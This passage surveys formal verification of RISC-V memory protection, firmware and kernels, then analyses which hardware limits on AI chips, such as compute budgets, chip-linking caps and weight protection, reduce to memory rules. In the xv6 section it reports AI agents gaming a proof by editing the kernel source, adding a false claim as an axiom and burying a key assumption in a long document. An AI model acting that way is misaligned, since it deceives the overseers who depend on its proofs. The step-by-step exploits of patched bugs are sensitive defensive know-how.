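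The practical danger here is small. An aligned access of eight bytes or fewer can straddle a region's edge only if the region is four bytes long or has a top-of-range boundary at an odd multiple of four, and Keystone's monitor region has neither. Still, overlap between regions was one of the few awkward cases the formulas had to cover. The full set of rules fits on a couple of pages, and an accelerator's rules would be much longer.

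### The TLB, the page-table walker and the software

The proof leaves out the TLB, the page-table walker (the hardware that reads page tables) and the software that sets the PMP registers. *Address checking in Rocket*, a set of technical notes on the processor, lists the same gaps. It describes separate first-level TLBs for instructions and data, a shared second-level TLB, and a walker with its own cache.

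The TLB matters because the core may keep using PMPChecker's result after the check. In *Developing security monitors on RISC-V*, Nelson and Wang (2019) examined the U54, a commercial core from SiFive that stores the results of PMP checks in its TLB. They wrote a program that alternated between two addresses, each in its own PMP region, over 4,096 rounds. With two page-sized regions, the program caused only two TLB misses, so nearly every access relied on a stored result. With two eight-byte regions, the misses grew in proportion to the number of rounds, because the core has just one TLB entry for regions that do not fit page boundaries. A proof about PMPChecker covers only the computation of a result, so it would not cover the reuse of stored results in nearly all of the page-sized test's accesses.

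Nelson and Wang also found a bug in how the U54's address translation hardware interacts with PMP. A superpage is a single page-table entry that covers a large area, up to 1 GiB on this core. When a program used a superpage larger than the surrounding PMP region, the core refused accesses that PMP allowed. The hardware's developers confirmed the bug, and the researchers avoided it by using 4 KiB pages. Cheang and colleagues cite this case. The bug didn't threaten secrecy because it only blocked permitted accesses, but a mistake in the same place could have allowed forbidden ones, even with a correct PMPChecker.

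Timing errors can also occur inside the processor's pipeline, which works on several instructions at once. According to *Dorami* (2024), a design for splitting up the privileges of a security monitor, Rocket Chip checks PMP permissions when it fetches an instruction, but a write to a PMP register takes effect only in the fourth cycle after the write instruction is fetched. The next few instructions could therefore pass a check against the old settings. Rocket Chip avoids this by emptying the pipeline after such a write and fetching those instructions again. The formulas cannot express the requirement that these instructions be checked against the new settings, because they treat the register contents as given and do not distinguish old values from new ones.

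The proof does not seem to have been extended to these parts as planned. Cheang's 2023 dissertation, *Formal Specification and Verification of Secure Information Flow for Hardware Platforms*, covers later work on speculative processors and enclaves that share memory, including a memory-sharing design implemented in Keystone. It has no chapter on the TLB or the page-table walker as part of the PMP proof.

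### The lock-bit fault

Four years before the Berkeley proof, another team found a PMP fault in Rocket Chip, outside PMPChecker. In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018), Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues looked for ways a program could learn a secret from protected memory. They modelled two copies of the processor that were identical except for the secret, which PMP made inaccessible to user-mode programs. A solver then searched for any program that would make the copies behave differently. If no such program exists, nothing a program can observe depends on the secret.

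The search found a mistake in how Rocket Chip implemented the lock bit. Locking a top-of-range entry should also freeze the previous address register, but the design left that register writable unless the previous entry was locked too. Privileged software could therefore move the start of a locked region without a reboot.

Suppose entry 3 is locked, grants no permissions and covers 0x80000000 to 0x8000FFFF. Address register 2, which contains 0x20000000, sets the start of this range, and register 3, which contains 0x20004000, sets the end. Entry 2 is otherwise unused, and entry 7 grants full access to all memory.

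1. An application tries to read 0x80004000. Entry 3 decides, and PMPChecker refuses.
2. Faulty or malicious machine-mode code writes 0x20004000 to register 2. The hart should ignore this write but carries it out.
3. Entry 3's region now starts where it ends, so it matches nothing.
4. The application tries again. Entry 7 decides, and PMPChecker grants the read.

PMPChecker decides correctly both times, since the formulas require it to refuse access for the register contents in step 1 and grant it for those in step 4. The fault is in the logic that handles writes to the registers, and PMPChecker only receives the resulting contents. The designers had already fixed the fault when Fadiheh and colleagues published. But if the Berkeley team had run their 2022 proof on the faulty processor with the same PMPChecker, the proof would still have succeeded.

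Catching the fault takes a formula about two moments in time. Write addr(*i*) for the value in address register *i* and addr′(*i*) for its value one clock cycle later. Then for every *i* above 0:

locked(*i*) ∧ top-of-range(*i*) ∧ ¬reset → addr′(*i* − 1) = addr(*i* − 1)

The arrow means "implies". The formula is no harder to write than the other three, and one-step induction could probably prove it too. But somebody would have to think of the rule, and the model would have to include the registers and the logic that updates them.

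Fadiheh and colleagues wrote no property about locks either. They found the fault because it leaked a secret. A misread PMP rule therefore cannot introduce errors into their method as it can into hand-written formulas. But the method looks for leaks, so it would miss a fault like the superpage bug, which only refuses accesses it should allow. The proof also assumes that the cache works correctly and that the operating system never loads the secret itself.

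When the secret was only in main memory, the proof took 35 minutes and succeeded at the first attempt. The case where the cache also held a copy took much more work, because the secret could reach 23 internal registers and the researchers had to show that it went no further. One check took three hours of computing, and the analysis took ten person-days.

The same experiments contain an even clearer case of a correct permission check that fails to protect a secret. The researchers changed 17 lines in a design of about 250,000, removing a small delay in the cache. The modified processor passed all the standard RISC-V tests. An attacker's program could then do the following:

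1. It writes to a location of its own that uses a particular cache line, one of 256 in the example.
2. It tries to load the secret. PMP forbids this, but the refusal takes a few cycles to come into effect.
3. Meanwhile the next instruction has already started and uses the secret as an address.
4. If that address falls on the cache line from the first step, the processor has to wait for the write to finish, and the program runs slightly longer.

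After at most 256 attempts, the attacker knows eight bits of the secret, even though the processor blocks the forbidden load every time and the secret never reaches a register that software can read. The solver found the leak in three minutes.

### Other misreadings of the lock rule

Rocket Chip's designers got a single-sentence rule in the manual wrong by freezing too little. QEMU, the emulator, used to err in the opposite direction by ignoring writes to the previous entry's configuration as well as to its address register, although the rule freezes only the address. Francis (2021) corrected this in a patch titled *Fix the PMP is locked check when using TOR*, where "TOR" is the manual's abbreviation for top of range.

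Smepmp then changed the rule by adding the control bit that lets firmware edit locked entries, and QEMU's check for top-of-range entries did not account for that bit. Bradford (2025) fixed the check with a one-line patch, *Respect mseccfg.RLB bit for TOR mode PMP entry*. The three Berkeley formulas would also need revision for a processor with Smepmp.

Engineers can reduce the risk of misreading by not writing the formulas by hand. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof that checks the processor against a lightly modified version of its full definition in Sail, a language for executable instruction-set specifications. A prototype tool translates that definition into a form that hardware verifiers accept. An error in the definition would still carry over into the proof, but engineers can run ordinary programs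 on a Sail model, which gives them many more chances to notice a mistake than three formulas in a paper do.

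## Proofs that cover the whole processor and its software

A correct PMPChecker did not prevent the lock-bit fault or the cache leak because both lay elsewhere in the processor. Faulty machine-mode software can also undo a correct check. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups proved claims about a complete core, firmware, and an operating system with programs running on it. Most of this work builds on the Sail model, RISC-V's official executable specification. If one group proves that a circuit matches the Sail model and another proves that software is safe on the Sail model, the two results should in principle show that the software is safe on that circuit. So far, however, the results have covered different chips and different subsets of the rules.

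### A processor core that matches the Sail model

CHERIoT-Ibex is a small 32-bit RISC-V core that Microsoft designed for embedded devices. It protects memory with capabilities instead of PMP. A capability is a pointer that includes the range of addresses it can access, a set of permissions and a tag that marks it as valid. Software can make a capability only from an existing one, and the new one can never have a wider range or more permissions than the old. This rule is called monotonicity, and all of the protection depends on it.

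*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* proves that if the core and the Sail model start in the same state, they send memory the same sequence of reads and writes, however long they run. This covers far more than a permission check. On a core with PMP, a fault like Rocket Chip's lock-bit error could lead to an access that the Sail model does not allow, so a proof of this kind would fail even if nobody had written a formula about locks. The proof does not cover timing, because two cores can send the same sequence at different speeds.

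The argument has four parts:

1. Treat instruction fetching separately, because the Sail model doesn't describe an instruction cache.
2. For each type of instruction, prove that the core changes its state exactly as the Sail model prescribes.
3. Prove that nothing changes between instructions, so the state after one is the state in which the next begins.
4. Prove that the core keeps going, on the assumption that memory responds and awaited interrupts arrive within a fixed number of clock cycles.

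The last part is a liveness property: it requires that something eventually happens. Without it, a core that froze at start-up would satisfy the other parts, because it would never send memory a wrong request.

Most of these proofs use *k*-induction: the tool assumes that a property has held for *k* clock cycles in a row and tries to show that it holds in the next. A first attempt often fails because the tool considers internal states that the core can never reach. For each such failure, the engineers worked out why the state was unreachable and proved that as an additional invariant. They found almost all the invariants this way, by hand. For example, the core stores each capability's bounds in compressed form with two precomputed correction terms, so the proof needs an invariant about those terms.

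The work exposed about 30 bugs, most of them in the handling of capabilities. Four broke monotonicity, so a program could have gained more access than it was granted. The same researchers applied the method to the ordinary Ibex core, which has PMP and Smepmp, and found one bug, in the PMP check on instruction fetches. The first design probably had more bugs because its capability hardware was new, and an accelerator's isolation hardware may well be new too.

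The result relies on the Sail model, on a prototype program that translates it into the hardware language SystemVerilog, and on Jasper, a commercial verification tool. The core is also very simple, with a three-stage pipeline and no branch predictor, virtual memory or built-in cache.

### What arbitrary code cannot do

A core that matches the Sail model is only as safe as the model. The model defines each instruction separately and includes no statement that a user-mode program can never change memory that PMP blocks it from accessing. That guarantee should follow from all the instruction definitions together, and Huyghebaert and colleagues set out to prove that it does.

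An ordinary software proof establishes a contract of the form {*P*} program {*Q*}. If condition *P* holds at the start, the program runs without error, and *Q* holds if it finishes. A universal contract has the same form but applies to every program, including ones written by an attacker. The researchers state it in separation logic, where *P* also lists the registers and memory locations that the program owns. A program can change only what it owns. In effect, the contract limits an unknown program to the memory that PMP opens to it.

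They tested this on a "femtokernel", a tiny machine-mode program that uses PMP to protect its private data and then runs unknown code. The proof combines an ordinary contract for the femtokernel with the universal contract for everything else to show that the private data stays intact whatever the unknown code does. A claim about an accelerator would also have to hold for unknown code, because a cloud provider cannot examine every customer's program in advance.

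The contract covers only integrity, and only through direct channels, so it doesn't rule out unknown code learning a secret, for instance through timing. The model has only two PMP entries, both in top-of-range mode, and omits supervisor mode and virtual memory. The researchers translated it from Sail by hand. The proof concerns the instruction set, so it doesn't apply to a circuit that departs from the Sail model.

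### How firmware can defeat a correct check

Real machine-mode firmware is much larger than a femtokernel, and it does work on behalf of less privileged callers. OpenSBI, for example, can print text from memory to a debugging console, or read typed text into memory, at the operating system's request. PMP normally doesn't stop machine mode from accessing the firmware's own memory, so the firmware has to check in software that the caller is allowed to access the addresses it passes.

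Until May 2026, that software check had a hole. According to the copy of OpenSBI's change log that MINRES hosts, the function added the start address to the size to find the end of the range, without allowing for a sum too large for 64 bits. An attack could go like this:

1. The operating system asks for a range that starts at 0x80000000 and has a size of 0xFFFFFFFF80000000.
2. The firmware adds the two. The true sum is 2^64, which doesn't fit in 64 bits, so the result is 0.
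3. The firmware checks addresses one stretch at a time for as long as the current address is below the end. Since 0x80000000 is not below 0, it checks nothing.
4. The function reports that the range is permitted, and the firmware carries out the request on memory closed to the operating system.

On QEMU's virtual machine, OpenSBI starts at 0x80000000. The programmer Takumi Hara fixed the fault by making the function reject any non-empty range whose computed end is not above its start.

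The PMP circuit behaves correctly in this attack. The firmware makes the access in machine mode, and both the Berkeley formulas and the Sail model require the circuit to grant it. Smepmp wouldn't help, because it removes machine mode's access to the operating system's memory, but the firmware still needs access to its own memory. A contract for the function itself would have caught the fault by requiring that, whenever the function returns "permitted", the caller may access every byte in the range. A solver would easily have found an overflow that violates this contract.

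### Taking firmware out of machine mode

Proving such contracts for all of a vendor's firmware would be a large job. The firmware for the ThunderX-1 server chip has more than a million lines of C and includes a Lua interpreter. *The Design and Implementation of a Virtual Firmware Monitor* (Castes, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes Miralis, a program of about 6,200 lines of Rust that takes away the firmware's privileges instead. Miralis runs in machine mode and moves the vendor's unmodified firmware into user mode. Whenever the firmware tries to execute a privileged instruction, the hart transfers control to Miralis, which carries out the instruction on a separate copy of the control registers.

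PMP makes this awkward, because the firmware expects to have PMP entries of its own. Miralis puts its own entries first, where they take priority, and lets the firmware use later ones. On a chip with eight entries, the firmware gets three. Two of PMP's rules then need special treatment:

- In top-of-range mode, entry 0 always starts at address zero. The firmware's "entry 0" is really a later entry, so it would start wherever the previous one ended. Miralis puts a dummy entry containing zero in front of it.
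- Unlocked entries don't restrict machine mode, but they do restrict user mode, where the firmware now runs. Miralis therefore grants full permissions in those entries while the firmware is running.

It would be easy to get this wrong, so the researchers checked it against pmpCheck, the Sail model's own PMP function. Let *v* be the register contents that the firmware believes it has set, and let *c*(*v*) be the contents that Miralis really installs. For every *v* and every address *x*, a load or store has to satisfy one of two conditions:

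- If *x* belongs to Miralis or to a device that Miralis imitates, pmpCheck refuses the access under *c*(*v*).
- Otherwise, pmpCheck gives the same answer under *c*(*v*) as under *v*.

Nobody had to write the PMP rules out again, so a slip like the one in the printed Berkeley formulas could not creep in.

They checked the privileged instructions in a similar way. Miralis and the Sail model must finish each instruction in the same state for all possible values of 84 control registers. The full check took just under two hours.

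The researchers found and fixed 21 bugs during development, three of them in the handling of PMP. The most serious of these three let the firmware overwrite PMP settings beyond its allotted entries. Another allowed the reserved combination of write permission without read permission. The third was a misplaced parenthesis that produced the wrong bit mask for PMP settings.

The checks cover 43% of Miralis's code. The rest, including the assembly code and a shortcut for the operating system's most common requests, is part of the trusted computing base. Castes and colleagues also did not verify the policy module that keeps the firmware out of the operating system's memory or the one that reimplements Keystone, so both must be trusted too. The checks therefore support the claim that the firmware cannot read or overwrite Miralis, but the claim that the operating system is safe from the firmware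 rests partly on unverified code. Miralis would still limit a fault like OpenSBI's. A caller could trick the firmware into exposing the firmware's own memory, but the firmware would have no access to Miralis's.

A larger gap for accelerators is that the boards in the experiments had no IOPMP to check memory accesses by devices. Miralis stops the firmware from controlling any device capable of DMA, but the operating system can still control such a device and could use it to overwrite Miralis. A chip that moves most of its data by DMA would need to close this gap.

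### Process isolation in Tock

Tock is an operating system for microcontrollers. Google uses it in a security chip and Microsoft in its Pluton 2 security processor. These chips have no paging hardware, so the Tock kernel isolates processes with PMP on RISC-V and with a similar circuit, the memory protection unit (MPU), on Arm. The kernel changes the PMP or MPU settings each time it switches to a process, much as Keystone does.

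*TickTock* (Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proved that each process can access its own code, stack, data and heap, and nothing else. The proof uses Flux, which lets programmers attach logical conditions to Rust code and checks them with an SMT solver. For instance, if a programmer declares that the end of a memory range is always greater than its start, Flux reports any function that could build a range without ensuring this.

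The attempt to verify the original kernel turned up seven bugs, six of which broke isolation. The paper describes three in detail:

- Arm's MPU puts strict limits on the size and alignment of regions. The kernel's way of meeting them could make a process's memory overlap with memory that the kernel keeps for itself, so the process could access kernel data.
- The Arm code that switches to a process omitted the step that lowers the privilege level. The process then started with the kernel's privileges and could bypass the MPU, however carefully the kernel had set it up.
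- A process could ask to resize its memory with values that pushed a subtraction below zero, which crashed the kernel. This one didn't break isolation, but a similar error easily could have.

Tock was already written in Rust, which rules out many memory errors, but none of these three.

The researchers traced much of the trouble to a single interface that both planned a process's memory and satisfied the hardware's alignment rules, so the kernel's record of that memory could differ from what the hardware enforced. They separated the two jobs in TickTock, their version of the kernel. Verification then took less than a minute instead of more than five, and the speed of switching between processes stayed within 0.3% of the original. The proof needed about 3,500 lines of annotations for 22,000 lines of Rust, which looks like a practical amount of work for a product.

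TickTock's proof covers all the ARMv7-M platforms that Tock supports and three 32-bit RISC-V platforms, but it covers interrupts and context switches only on Arm. If the RISC-V code also failed to lower the privilege level, the proof would not reveal it.

### A whole operating system on eight harts

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, with processes, a file system and support for several cores. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it on a model of a complete computer. They took the Sail model for each of eight harts and added their own models of shared memory, a disk controller that uses DMA, other devices and power failures.

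Under the main theorem, if the machine starts with the exact bytes of the compiled kernel in memory and a given disk image, the kernel's invariants always hold, regardless of the order in which the harts and devices act or when the power fails. It follows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent through a crash. Because the theorem concerns the compiled bytes, nobody has to trust the compiler.

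A second theorem covers several user programs as well. If somebody types "echo hello world" at the console, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

Eight harts and a disk controller can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways. To handle this, the proof extends separation logic's idea of ownership. Only one party at a time can own a changeable memory location, and a lock owns the data it protects until some code acquires the lock and takes ownership. The proof of a function can then go through its instructions one by one as if nothing else were running.

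The same scheme covers the disk controller. When the kernel submits a request, it passes ownership of the buffer to the controller and regains it when the transfer is done. If the kernel reused the buffer before then, the proof would fail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich know of no earlier machine-checked kernel proof in which a DMA device runs alongside the processor. An accelerator's copy engines would need very similar treatment, and this may be the most useful part of the work for such chips.

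The proof also contains its own version of a universal contract. It covers a hart that starts in user mode at any address, with any register contents. Whichever instruction the hart executes, it either stays in user mode and within the process's memory or enters the kernel at the proper place. Checking every instruction unexpectedly showed that one of them lets a user program put the core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core.

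The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. One kernel bug directly affected isolation. RISC-V doesn't require a core's instruction cache to reflect changes in memory, so after the kernel loaded a new program into reused memory, a core could keep executing leftover instructions from the previous program. The fix was a single instruction that makes the core fetch its instructions again. Another bug had gone unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, which by default updates certain page-table bits automatically. On hardware that follows the specification, the kernel must update those bits itself unless it turns on automatic updates, and xv6 never turned them on.

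The theorem does not establish liveness or noninterference. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, although running xv6 shows that it does print. The missing noninterference guarantee matters more to a cloud provider, because one process might still be able to leak information to another. For example, a process could perhaps learn how much memory others are using by checking whether its own requests for memory fail. The memory model also keeps each core's writes in order, but the RISC-V standard allows chips to reorder them, so the theorem does not cover chips that do.

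### Errors in the official specification

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the Sail model itself. A page-table entry has bits that record whether a program has accessed or changed the page, and the hardware can set them. In the model, it could go wrong as follows:

1. Hart A reads a page-table entry in order to translate an address.
2. On hart B, the kernel clears the entry because it wants to free the page.
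3. Hart A writes its old copy of the entry back, with the "accessed" bit set.

The page-table entry is valid again, so a program could keep access to a page that the kernel treats as free and may reassign. The researchers noticed this when they could not prove an invariant about page tables, and the model's developers agreed that it was a real error. In the corrected model, the hart checks and updates the entry in one indivisible step.

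A circuit with the same flaw could have passed a proof against the uncorrected model. The CHERIoT-Ibex result is unaffected because that core has no virtual memory. Proofs about software that depends on the model are much more likely to find such mistakes.

The programs that translate the model can also contain errors. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof needed a translation of Sail into SystemVerilog, Miralis needed one into Rust, and the xv6 proof needed one for the proof assistant Rocq. When an AI agent later moved the xv6 proof to Lean, another proof assistant, it found an error in the Lean translator. Given a condition "A and B", the translated model carried out B's side effects even when A was false.

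In other places the model is too narrow. It gives the TLB exactly 64 entries and allows each page only one position, while real chips vary. The researchers wrote 77 tests to compare their complete model with QEMU, a StarFive board and a simulation of the open-source CVA6 core, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk controller always finished requests in order, while QEMU's sometimes did not, so they had to correct the model and then the proof.

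For xv6, only tests link the model to the chip. Proving that the chip matches the model would require a proof like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex, but for a much larger processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite the earlier Bedrock2 project, whose verified lightbulb controller connects software to a verified processor, but that system has only one hart and no interrupts, page tables or DMA.

### What the xv6 proof cost, and what people still did

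Cost has long been the obvious objection to proofs like these. The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 lines for every line of kernel source, and the two researchers behind it consider that much detail impractical to write by hand. Tools generated about 330,000 of the lines, and AI agents (Anthropic's Claude Code) wrote the rest. The project took 102 days from the initial idea and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rent of some cloud machines. These figures exclude the researchers' time, which was surely the larger expense.

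The length of the proof matters little to a certifier, because a 24-core machine can recheck everything in 81 minutes. People have to read only the theorem and the definitions behind it. For the console theorem, that means about 4,600 lines, plus the roughly 21,000 lines of the translated Sail model.

Updating a proof when the software changes has also become easier. Almost any change to the kernel's source moves addresses throughout the compiled code and breaks unrelated proofs. The researchers switched xv6 versions 26 times. In the 25 cases they could time, repairing the proof took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions from a person, and the longest repair took about 12 hours. Repair time matters because vendors patch firmware often, and a proof that took months to repair would always cover an old version.

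The researchers still had to do considerable work, typing 6,058 instructions. Half were 13 words or shorter, such as a request to finish a particular proof, and the longer ones mostly dealt with design. Without guidance, the agents described the file system in terms of individual bytes on disk and struggled with the detail, until the researchers made them define files and directories first. The agents were also weak at deciding which code should own which data. Several times an agent worked for days without making progress, and the researchers discarded its work and set a more precise goal. Other agents could sometimes provide this guidance instead. One two-day stall ended after two more agents reviewed the design in about ten rounds over a few hours.

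Two attempts by an agent to prove a false claim suggest what a certifier should watch for. The claim was false because of a real kernel bug that the agent had not noticed. On one attempt, the agent changed the kernel's source so that the proof would work. On another, it added the claim as an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. The researchers caught the change because the agent had no permission to alter the official source, and the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom that the main theorem used.

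The other incident is more worrying, because no automatic check would have caught it. The theorem about surviving crashes did not show that the system could recover from one, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh, undamaged copy of the original disk after every crash. An agent had written this down in a long design document, but the researchers had not read to the end and learned of it only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

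Rocq can check that a proof establishes its theorem, but only someone who knows the system can judge whether the theorem is useful. Both researchers were unusually well qualified to do this because Kaashoek co-wrote xv6 and the two had published on verified file systems since 2015. An accelerator company's engineers would probably need longer at first. They would also have to write an equivalent of the Sail model for the accelerator, although a vendor such as NVIDIA, which already verifies some of its own firmware, would have a head start.

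### From the checker to the whole system

| Proof | Claim gained | What it leaves out or trusts |
|---|---|---|
| PMPChecker in Rocket Chip (2022) | For any register contents, the permission bits match handwritten formulas | TLB, page-table walker, register updates, all software |
| CHERIoT-Ibex (2025) | A whole core sends memory the same reads and writes as the Sail model | Timing, errors in the Sail model, all software |
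| Universal contract for PMP (2023) | No user-mode program, however hostile, can directly change memory that PMP closes to it | Secrecy, the circuit, most PMP entries and modes |
| Miralis (2025) | Firmware's privileged instructions and PMP settings behave as in the Sail model, and Miralis's memory stays closed to the firmware | 57% of the code, policies that protect the operating system, DMA that the operating system controls |
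| TickTock (2025) | Each process can access only its own memory | Interrupts and context switches on RISC-V |
| xv6 (2026) | No user program can corrupt the kernel, with eight harts, DMA and power failures | Liveness, noninterference, the match between model and chip |

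## Which limits on AI work can be stated as memory rules

A PMP decision depends only on a single access, the hart's privilege mode and what the registers contain at that moment. Any limit that depends only on these three things is a memory rule, and a proof like the one for PMPChecker could cover it.

People who want limits on AI chips mostly worry about things other than memory isolation, such as how much computing went into a model, how many chips worked on it and who has a copy. Most of these limits include a memory rule, but that rule is usually a small part of what must be true for the limit to hold.

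### What researchers want the chip to limit

Metering is the simplest proposal. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity and signs the total with a private key. An auditor can then compare the total with the developer's report. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Licensing goes further, because the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which expires after a set amount of computation.

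Other proposals cap the number of chips that can work together, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. One design joins a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside it and only slow ones to the outside. A looser design gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it can work with, and only a regulator or another trusted body can change that limit.

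A third concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip encrypt the weights before they leave it, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. A developer could then run a model on another country's chips without handing over a usable copy.

Developers might also want to prove how they trained a model, for instance that they stayed under a compute limit or left out a certain dataset. One method stores fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer later gives an auditor the full snapshots that match those fingerprints, with the code and data that explain how each snapshot led to the next.

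Finally, a chip could help prove where it is by answering a challenge from a server at a known place. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

### What the guarantee processor sees and blocks

Petrie and colleagues call the combination of a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists what the guarantee processor might observe: the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. Performance counters are precise but only as trustworthy as the accelerator that keeps them. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, but it gives only a rough idea of what the accelerator is doing.

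What the guarantee processor can block depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the necessary functions:

| Change | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host | A signed record of what ran | The owner can simply run other software |
| New firmware on the accelerator | The chip stops without regular authorization | Only the manufacturer can normally sign it, and physical attacks can sometimes defeat the signature check |
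| Added or replaced component, such as a network card | Works with existing accelerators | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| New circuitry on the chip or its board | Best access to data, hardest to remove | Roughly 4 to 8 years before such chips displace older ones in leading AI development |

The strongest variant is an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. It can treat the accelerator as a black box. It can also control the encryption keys for traffic between chips, so that an unapproved chip without a key cannot read the data.

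But an interlock has to keep up with the data passing through it. On NVIDIA's H100, data moves between the processor and its memory at about 3,000 GB per second, over the fast links to other GPUs at 900 GB per second, and over PCIe at 128 GB per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively. They favour putting the interlock on the network card, partly because third parties could modify or replace the card.

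A network card can block outgoing results and incoming data, but it cannot by itself stop an accelerator from working on data it already has. The host processor also usually has its own route for sending commands to the accelerator. A network card is therefore better suited to capping the number of linked chips than to capping the work of one chip.

### A compute budget in a protected counter

Suppose a regulator licenses one accelerator for 10^21 operations, and the guarantee processor keeps the running total in a memory location. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so the budget would last about six days at full speed. For the limit to work, five things must hold:

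1. Only the guarantee processor can write the counter.
2. The counter includes all the work.
3. Work stops when the total reaches the limit.
4. The guarantee processor runs only approved code.
5. A reset does not restore the budget.

Write protection for the counter is an ordinary memory rule. The check blocks any write to the counter's address unless it comes from the guarantee processor. It uses the requester's identity where PMP uses the privilege mode, but it still decides each access from its current inputs. An SMT solver could prove this check correct much as Z3 did for PMPChecker. As with PMP, somebody would also have to show that no copy engine or host port can bypass the check.

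This rule alone does not limit the accelerator's work. If the guarantee processor never updated the counter, the total would stay at zero and the accelerator could run for years without breaking the rule.

The counter must never be lower than the number of operations the accelerator has done under the licence. This invariant links the counter to every unit capable of arithmetic, so the proof has to cover the accelerator's circuits and show by induction that no step breaks it. The counter must also be large enough not to return to zero, which a 64-bit counter that adds one for each operation would do after about two hours and 35 minutes. Petrie and Aarne allow 96 bits, which is ample. If the guarantee processor estimates work from power use instead, no exact proof is possible, and experiments have to establish how far off the estimate can be.

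Counting becomes harder when several chips share a job. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a separate total for every chip that has contributed to its data, and sends these totals with any data it passes on. The receiving interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. Separate totals give the correct figure of 3,000, whereas with a single total chip A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and count its own operations twice, getting 5,000. A proof would need an invariant that holds for every order in which messages can arrive, as the xv6 proof does for its eight harts.

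No proof about the chips can show where outside data came from. A developer could save the results of one training run and load them into the next as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors inspect incoming data, or delaying it by several months. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, splitting 10^27 operations across ten runs would add more than two years of waiting.

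**Stopping at the limit.** Once the total reaches the budget, every arithmetic unit must stop starting new operations within a fixed number of clock cycles. This property resembles the liveness part of the CHERIoT-Ibex proof, with a definite deadline. The deadline need not be tight, because a one-second delay would exceed this budget by only 0.0002%. The proof must also cover the case where the guarantee processor crashes. In the safest design, the accelerator can run only with a permission that expires unless the guarantee processor keeps renewing it, so a crash stops the work.

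**Running approved code.** When the device starts, it has to check that the right parties have signed the guarantee processor's firmware. This requires a proof about software and the assumption that nobody can forge a signature. Petrie and Aarne give sample code that accepts an update if at least *k* of a list of parties have signed it. The code counts distinct names, so if one party's key appeared under two names, one signature could count twice. A proof would have to require that all the keys differ. The sample code also ignores version numbers, so it would accept an old release with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne list protection against such rollbacks as a separate requirement, and a proof of this condition would have to include it. An attacker might also disturb the chip's voltage during the check, which is one reason for the enclosure.

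To show that a budget survives a reset, the proof must establish that the remaining budget is never larger after a reset or power cut than it was before. The total must be in memory that keeps its contents without power. Saving it after every operation would be far too slow, but the guarantee processor could deduct an hour's work in advance, about 7 × 10^18 operations, and forfeit whatever is left if the power fails. It would then save the total only about 140 times over the whole budget. It must record each deduction before allowing the work, because otherwise the owner could cut the power in between and get the same hour again. Proofs about file systems that survive crashes deal with similar mistakes.

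Petrie and Aarne's scheme deliberately sets the counter to zero when an accelerator restarts. This suits their purpose because the counter measures the work behind a particular piece of data, and a restart also erases the accelerator's data. If the same counter were used as a budget, the owner would get a new allowance at every restart. The owner could also get a new allowance without restarting if the same licence could be loaded twice.

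### Applying the same test to the other limits

| Proposed limit | What a memory rule can enforce | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metered or licensed compute | Only the guarantee processor writes the counter and licence record | Counting, stopping, approved code and resets |
| Fixed set of linked chips | Each chip accepts memory requests only from listed chips | Each chip's identity, and the absence of other routes |
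| Adjustable cap on linked chips | Only the guarantee processor changes the list of partners | The number of partners, and who authorized a change |
| No copying out of weights | No off-chip requester reads the weights directly | Whether permitted outputs carry the weights |
| Claims about training | Only the guarantee processor writes the log or reads the signing key | Whether the log matches what ran |
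| Location | Only the guarantee processor reads the signing key | Timing measurements from known servers |

Restricting work to a fixed set of chips comes closest to a pure memory rule, because each chip can check individual accesses, such as whether chip 7 may write to chip 3's memory. But a correct check on each chip would not necessarily keep two pods apart. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the pods could train on different data and exchange only averaged model updates, through a few tampered-with devices. The attacker would not need to compromise the other chips.

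A memory rule can stop a copy engine from sending out the weights file. But a program that runs the model must be allowed to read the weights, and it could write them in disguised form to the buffer for the model's answers without breaking the rule. The usual way to rule out such a leak is to prove noninterference, which would require that the outputs not depend on the weights. Since a model's answers do depend on its weights, the proof would need an exception for the answers, and that exception could also allow the leak.

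A limit on output speed would at least slow the theft. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, or 810 GB at two bytes each. At 1 MB per second, copying them all would take more than nine days. But a speed limit also needs a counter, so most of the conditions for the compute budget apply to it too.

### Training, inference and purpose

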